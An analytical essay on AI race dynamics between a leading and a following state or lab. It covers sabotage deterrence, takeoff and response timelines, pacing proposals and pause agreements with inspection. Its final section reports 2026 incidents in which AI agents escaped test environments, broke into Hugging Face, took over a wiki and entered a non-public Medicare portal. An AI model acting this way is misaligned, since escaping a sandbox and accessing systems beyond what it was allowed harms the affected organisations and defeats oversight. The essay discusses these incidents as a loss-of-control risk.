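In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival came close to superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks that corrupt training runs and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage would come before the leader had won, so the follower would not need forces that could survive an attack by superintelligence.

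Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such threats are practical because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have poor security. A successful attack would lengthen the response window. In Li Gan's example, a follower would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, and a six-month halt would close about two-thirds of the capability gap.

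Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into steps, with the United States as leader and China as follower. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps hold. Raising every estimate by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering them all by ten would give 15 per cent.

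Detection is one difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that AI might go from automating its own research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years. But a follower might need up to six months just to recognise an advance that the leader kept secret.

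Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI development has no such clear red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also finds that the proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line, and point out that vague threats can still deter. The United States has never said exactly what would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet no state has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

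Pruet and colleagues reason that a follower has little to gain from attacking if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but much more if the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage suddenly. The follower would therefore have the strongest reason to attack in a fast takeoff, when it would have the least time to notice what was happening.

Critics also fear escalation. Delaney expects China to worry that strikes on American soil would lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that physical attacks would remain a last resort, because a frontier project could use its own AI systems to fix security flaws and resist cyberattacks. A follower whose cyberattacks no longer worked would have to choose between a physical attack and doing nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed warnings, inspections and gradual steps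 would reduce them. These measures are worth preparing, but they require cooperation that rivals may not achieve in time.

Sabotage would not stop progress everywhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers reach the same capabilities without huge data centres. Delaney thinks China would probably have to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. In that case the threat of sabotage would slow both countries, and the follower would catch up less than if only the leader stopped.

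### When slow deployment protects followers

The leader faces many of the same delays as its rivals. Its best designs for drones or missile defences still have to go through procurement, testing and production. If those steps take five years, a follower six months behind in AI has time to copy the designs or build defences. Slow deployment also weakens the feedback in RAND's model, because a leader that makes little use of its AI learns less from it.

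These delays protect followers only in part, because some uses of AI avoid them. A company can use a new model for its own AI research the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or ministries to adopt it. Cyber operations don't need factories. JPMorganChase warns that models like Anthropic's Mythos, which finds software flaws that experts have missed, could widen gaps in capability overnight.

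Defenders cannot deploy as quickly as attackers. An attacker can use a new software flaw within hours of finding it. The defender has to find the same flaw, write a fix, and get every bank, hospital and power company to install it. So if the leader is attacking, slow deployment hurts the follower but hardly slows the leader.

A leader that could disable the follower's data centres this way might still be unable to stop nuclear retaliation, because states can keep their nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks.

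## What each pairing of takeoff time and response time implies

A follower's slowest response to an AI leader can take more than ten times as long as its fastest. The follower has time for most responses if takeoff lasts several years, but for almost none if takeoff is short.

### Twelve pairings

The table compares four responses with three takeoff times. It assumes that a follower needs one month to notice the leader's advance and two to decide, and that the response window closes when the takeoff ends. The mobilization times in the column headings include those three months. The table also assumes that a planned data centre has 3 to 12 months of work left. The low end of the range for domestic chips is for expanding existing factories and the high end is for building new ones. Replacing foreign lithography machines could take even longer.

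| Takeoff time | Reassign chips (4–6 months) | Finish planned data centres (6–15 months) | Order new data centres (16–27 months) | Build a domestic chip supply (3–6 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 months | Mostly late. Only idle chips arrive in time, so optimism fails unless the follower prepared in advance | Late, except for sites that were about to open. Hardly helps optimism | Late. No help | Late. No help |
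| 12–18 months | In time. Optimism is reasonable if the follower has many chips to move | Mostly in time. Supports optimism if the follower adds compute faster than the leader | Usually late. The fastest projects could help at the end of an 18-month takeoff | Late. Optimism fails for a follower that has few chips and cannot import more |
| Several years | In time, but the gain comes only once | In time. Supports optimism | In time. Strong support for optimism about followers that can buy chips | Partly in time. Supports optimism about China only if the takeoff is long |

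The AI Futures Project's forecasts make the middle row the most likely. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the median forecasts for going from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI range from 9 to 18 months. The 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so even the fastest forecast gives about a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts long enough to build new data centres.

### A follower six months behind

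Suppose the leader reaches an Automated Coder on 1 January 2027, and the follower is on course to do so on 1 July. The takeoff ends at Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the leader reaches after four months in one case and 18 in the other. Both cases use the same assumptions:

- The follower starts with half the leader's research compute, just enough to stay six months behind without copying.
- It notices on 1 February, decides by 1 April and finishes moving its chips on 1 July. This triples its research compute, but none of the chips help before that date.
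- As in Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, compute doubles every six months, and better AI eventually makes research ten times as productive.
- The leader does not react, and the follower copies nothing.
- The window closes three months after the leader finishes. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier.

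The calculation uses Gan's capability index, F, which goes from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. Between months t₁ and t₂, a project advances as follows:

**increase in 1 − 10^(−F) = A·κ·(2^(t₂/12) − 2^(t₁/12))**

Here κ is the project's research speed compared with the leader's when their AI is equally good. For the follower, κ is 0.71 at first and 1.22 once its research compute has tripled. A is 0.492 for an 18-month takeoff and 3.46 for a four-month one. A project finishes when 1 − 10^(−F) reaches 0.9. The follower is at zero on 1 July 2027, so in the 18-month takeoff it finishes when 0.492 × 1.22 × (2^(t/12) − 1.41) equals 0.9, where t is about 18.5 months.

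| Date | Four-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Leader has an Automated Coder | Leader has an Automated Coder |
| 1 February 2027 | Follower notices | Follower notices |
| 1 April 2027 | Follower decides | Follower decides |
| 1 May 2027 | Leader finishes | Leader is at 0.06 on the index |
| 1 July 2027 | Follower's chips are ready, and it has an Automated Coder | Follower's chips are ready, and it has an Automated Coder |
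| 1 August 2027 | Window closes | |
| 13 September 2027 | Follower finishes, six weeks too late | |
| 1 July 2028 | | Leader finishes, with the follower at 0.83 |
| 15 July 2028 | | Follower finishes, 11 weeks before the deadline |
| 1 October 2028 | | Window closes |

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The follower succeeds if it finishes no more than three months after the leader.

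| Change | Months after the leader, four-month takeoff | Months after the leader, 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Follower moves no chips | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Follower's extra chips are ready on 1 January | 2.4 | Finishes 0.6 months before the leader |
| Noticing takes six months | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Leader raises its own research compute 1.4-fold on 1 July | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Follower raises its research compute only 1.4-fold | 5.4 | 4.2 |
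| Tripling research compute speeds up research only 1.3 times | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Follower has a ninth of the leader's compute before tripling its research share | 9.1 | 9.3 |

In the four-month takeoff, the follower succeeds only if it prepares, because its extra chips have to be working by late February, less than two months after the leader's advance. Otherwise, the outcome depends on when the window closes. If it stays open for six months after the leader finishes, the follower narrowly succeeds without moving any chips. If the leader then needs two years to build factories and weapons, even a data centre that the follower orders on 1 April 2027 could open in time.

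In the 18-month takeoff, the follower can be slow to notice and still succeed. Its success depends much more on how many chips it can move to research and how much they speed that research up. A large technology company with most of its chips in other uses might meet the deadline, but a rival that already uses most of its chips for research would miss it.

The last row uses the national ratio between China and the United States and assumes that copying stops on the first day. China would do better if it could keep copying, but moving its own chips would not be enough.

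### Rivals that are already mobilized

The follower in these cases is a latent rival. A near-equal laboratory, by contrast, already has a model almost as good as the leader's and is using its chips to develop the next one. It can therefore check the leader without any build-up, but it has little left to mobilize, so the outcome depends mostly on how far behind it starts.

On Gan's curve, a laboratory one month behind at the start of an 18-month takeoff trails by only 0.01 on the index. If it is still one month behind when the leader finishes, it trails by 0.25, and the leader's AI makes research 1.8 times as productive as the laboratory's AI does. In a four-month takeoff, the same one-month lag leaves a final gap of 0.54, and the leader's AI makes research 3.4 times as productive as the laboratory's does.

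If a rival laboratory finishes takeoff a month after the leader, the leader has a month to use its full advantage. That might be enough time for a cyberattack, but not to build a new air force. Near-equal laboratories could therefore restrain a leader while latent rivals mobilize, as long as the laboratories remain independent.

### How much a lead of months is worth

Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. As Amadori and colleagues quote him, a few months could then separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The four-month case supports this claim, since the follower still has no Automated Coder when the leader finishes.

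Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* uses the Gulf War to explain what such a gap could mean in battle. It says Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the US-led coalition in troops and tanks, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce decades of military progress very quickly.

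The comparison leaves out manufacturing. The coalition had already built its aircraft and missiles, but an AI leader might have 30 years' worth of new designs and no factories to make them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to leave other militaries hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", and he thinks China would be a formidable competitor if it mobilized. On his view, followers may have only months to stay close in AI, but they could have longer before the leader can defeat them with new weapons.

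Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, treats the size of the lead as something governments can choose. It describes two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The paper's case for a lasting lead depends on compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Because compute helps researchers find better algorithms, especially when AI does the research, Anthropic expects a lead in compute to compound into a lead in AI.

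Anthropic prefers the scenario with the long lead, which would largely remove China as a check. A follower 18 months behind would just be starting an 18-month takeoff when the leader finished its own. All the leading laboratories in that scenario are American, so any check during the takeoff would have to come from inside the United States or from its allies.

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies and governments to neglect safety, and that the United States can negotiate more productively with China when it is far ahead. Both are serious arguments against relying on balance, though Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. A long American lead could also give China more reason to sabotage American data centres. The new US rule on rented chips closes one of the loopholes Anthropic complained about, but the Chinese lag is still well short of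 12 months.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a marginal advantage in AI would bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure how much such automation would speed up AI progress. If the speed-up is modest, the takeoff could last for years and most responses would arrive in time.

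Slow manufacturing could also give rivals time to respond after a fast takeoff. Anthropic says a state could field a new AI capability in weeks, which is plausible for hacking software but much less so for anything that needs a factory.

### Slowing the leader on purpose

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a general pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait.

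Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. If the longer delay applied in the 18-month case and only the leader waited, the leader would finish after about 22 or 23 months. A follower that moved no chips would finish after 24, within the three-month limit. If a US law made two American companies wait, the lag between them might hardly change, but Chinese companies would have more time to catch up.

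Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly short. He assumes a takeoff might take six more generations of models, so six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. But a company can keep doing research with its older models while it waits. Lifland estimates a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by only about four weeks.

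A company can lose weeks on one project and hardly slow down overall. Anthropic also delayed a training run, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The run was delayed by six weeks, but research continued, and Lifland's model suggests that the delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The AI Futures Project has suggested four ways for the US government to slow American companies, which Lifland and colleagues describe:

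- It could pause frontier development, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- It could make them use at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for making AI more capable.
- It could let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research.
- It could limit the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors.

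Limiting the age of research models has its largest effect in a fast takeoff, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. The limit could therefore lengthen followers' window to respond most when that window is shortest.

The proposals assume that American companies have a lead they can use up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up, so slowing down alone could provide at most a year of extra time. If China came close, American companies could speed up again.

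Parrack is more confident that the United States can slow down without falling behind, because he thinks its main advantage is compute. If a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, it could cut its research compute by about 70 per cent and still match the Chinese laboratory's research speed, provided the two laboratories have equally good AI. It could use the freed compute for safety, security or customers. Parrack adds that better security would protect a lead that China might otherwise steal overnight.

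This has a limit. If a company had to cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 64 per cent to 5 per cent, it would do that research with about a thirteenth as much compute as before, and less than a third of the Chinese laboratory's compute. That would be safe only for a limited time, or if China slowed down too.

A leader that slows down also makes its own research capacity latent. If China secretly doubled its research speed, the United States would have to notice, decide to respond, and move its chips back to research. If the United States stayed at China's old pace for the six months this took, it would lose six months of its lead, which is most or all of what it has now. Evaluators inside American companies would help enforce the rules at home, but the government would also need a way to learn about Chinese progress.

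When the leader slows down, its rivals get closer. A balance-of-power optimist may welcome this, but *Agreements Have a Clock* treats it as a danger because the follower in its main example learns about safety at half the leader's speed. Under a rule that makes the leader use older models for research, the follower catches up in as little as 3.9 months, compared with 9.9 in an unrestricted race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 87 per cent. These percentages depend on assumed risks, but they illustrate how a policy that makes power more balanced can also make AI more dangerous.

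### Balance by agreement

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to slow down together, would delay superintelligence much longer. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030 because the two governments intervene. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow its arrival until the world is ready. The scenario is a recommendation and does not predict what governments will do.

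Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement would work without trust. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also helped write Plan A. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find existing ones through company records and inspections, and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The technology for monitoring these data centres would take one or two years to develop. In the mid-2030s, both countries would pause AI development at about the level of top human experts.

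Under the plan, the balance between the countries would depend on inspection instead of racing. The plan also covers economic growth, since equal AI would not keep the countries equal for long if one grew faster. If the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that both governments monitor.

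The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. Under Gan's equation, that time depends heavily on controlling new chips. With 1.5 per cent of the compute, research moves about an eighth as fast. If a country's whole stock would complete a takeoff in 18 months, the hidden stock would take four years if it doubled every six months, and more than 20 if it never grew.

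Better algorithms could also make a small hidden stock of chips more dangerous. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter pointed out that if both governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could secretly run many superintelligent systems. Inspectors might find almost all the chips and still miss enough to run those systems.

A pause becomes harder to enforce even if nobody cheats at first. Gan considers a leader and a follower that both stop improving AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The capability gap stays the same. But a follower that starts a secret programme later has more compute for it, so it reaches the leader's frozen capability sooner:

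| Time since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time if it cheats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 8.6 months |
| 2 years | 5.7 months |

If the leader needs ten months to discover the secret programme, it still has time to respond at the beginning of the pause but not a year into it. A response that takes six months in total is fast enough after one year but not after two. An agreement that keeps the same inspection schedule can therefore stop working even though the countries look as balanced as before.

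Gan estimates how much monitoring would deter cheating. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they find it within a window of w months is:

**chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−m·w)**

In Gan's example, cheating stops being worthwhile when m·w reaches 0.383, which corresponds to a 32 per cent chance of discovery. This requires an m of about 0.032 if the window, w, is 12 months, and about twice that, 0.067, if it is 5.7 months. Each country gains enough from the agreement to justify an m of up to 0.056, so the agreement stops being worthwhile once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

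The date depends on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8 months, while assuming that a country needs two months to restart its research brings it forward to 10.9 months. Plan A's pause would last about five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower chip growth or other safeguards. Another commenter on Plan A preferred to restrict the supply of compute instead of trying to stop progress in algorithms. Restricting compute would directly address the cause of the shrinking window.

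Near-equal rivals can check each other in a race, but an agreement to pause is harder for them because they have less time to respond to cheating. Deterring a follower six months behind takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring if it has as much compute as the leader, because it could catch up much sooner. If both countries have equally capable AI, a secret programme puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive.

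In Gan's main example, if the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader never responds, the follower passes the leader's frozen capability. The leader still finishes the takeoff first after it restarts. The threat is that the follower could do something decisive while it is ahead.

Governments can also prepare to respond faster. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two countries develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. These measures could shorten the time governments take to notice and decide, although a hotline helps only if the country with an incident to report uses it.

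### AI systems that nobody controls

A balance of power among states or companies can deter people from using AI against one another, but it does not by itself restrain an AI system that none of them controls. Amadori and colleagues describe a group of experts who roughly share Aschenbrenner's forecast of how fast AI will advance but think humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence. If they are right, a lead of months could matter a great deal without giving any government the advantage.

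AI systems already act outside their developers' limits. Parrack lists several incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, they took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. None of these agents came close to taking over the world, but the incidents happened even though a rival laboratory had equally capable AI.

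A rival could help in some cases. Its AI might find the flaws an escaped system was exploiting, or detect the system on other companies' computers. But the rival would need AI it could trust, and an emergency effort to catch up would leave less time for testing.

A lasting balance also requires more than one project to finish the takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 per cent if the danger ends when the first project finishes, and at 99 per cent if the other project continues to its own finish. Those figures are based on the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 per cent risk from a single full-speed takeoff, and they would be much lower for someone who considers AI easier to control. But at any level of risk, a follower that catches up by racing adds another powerful AI that could escape control.
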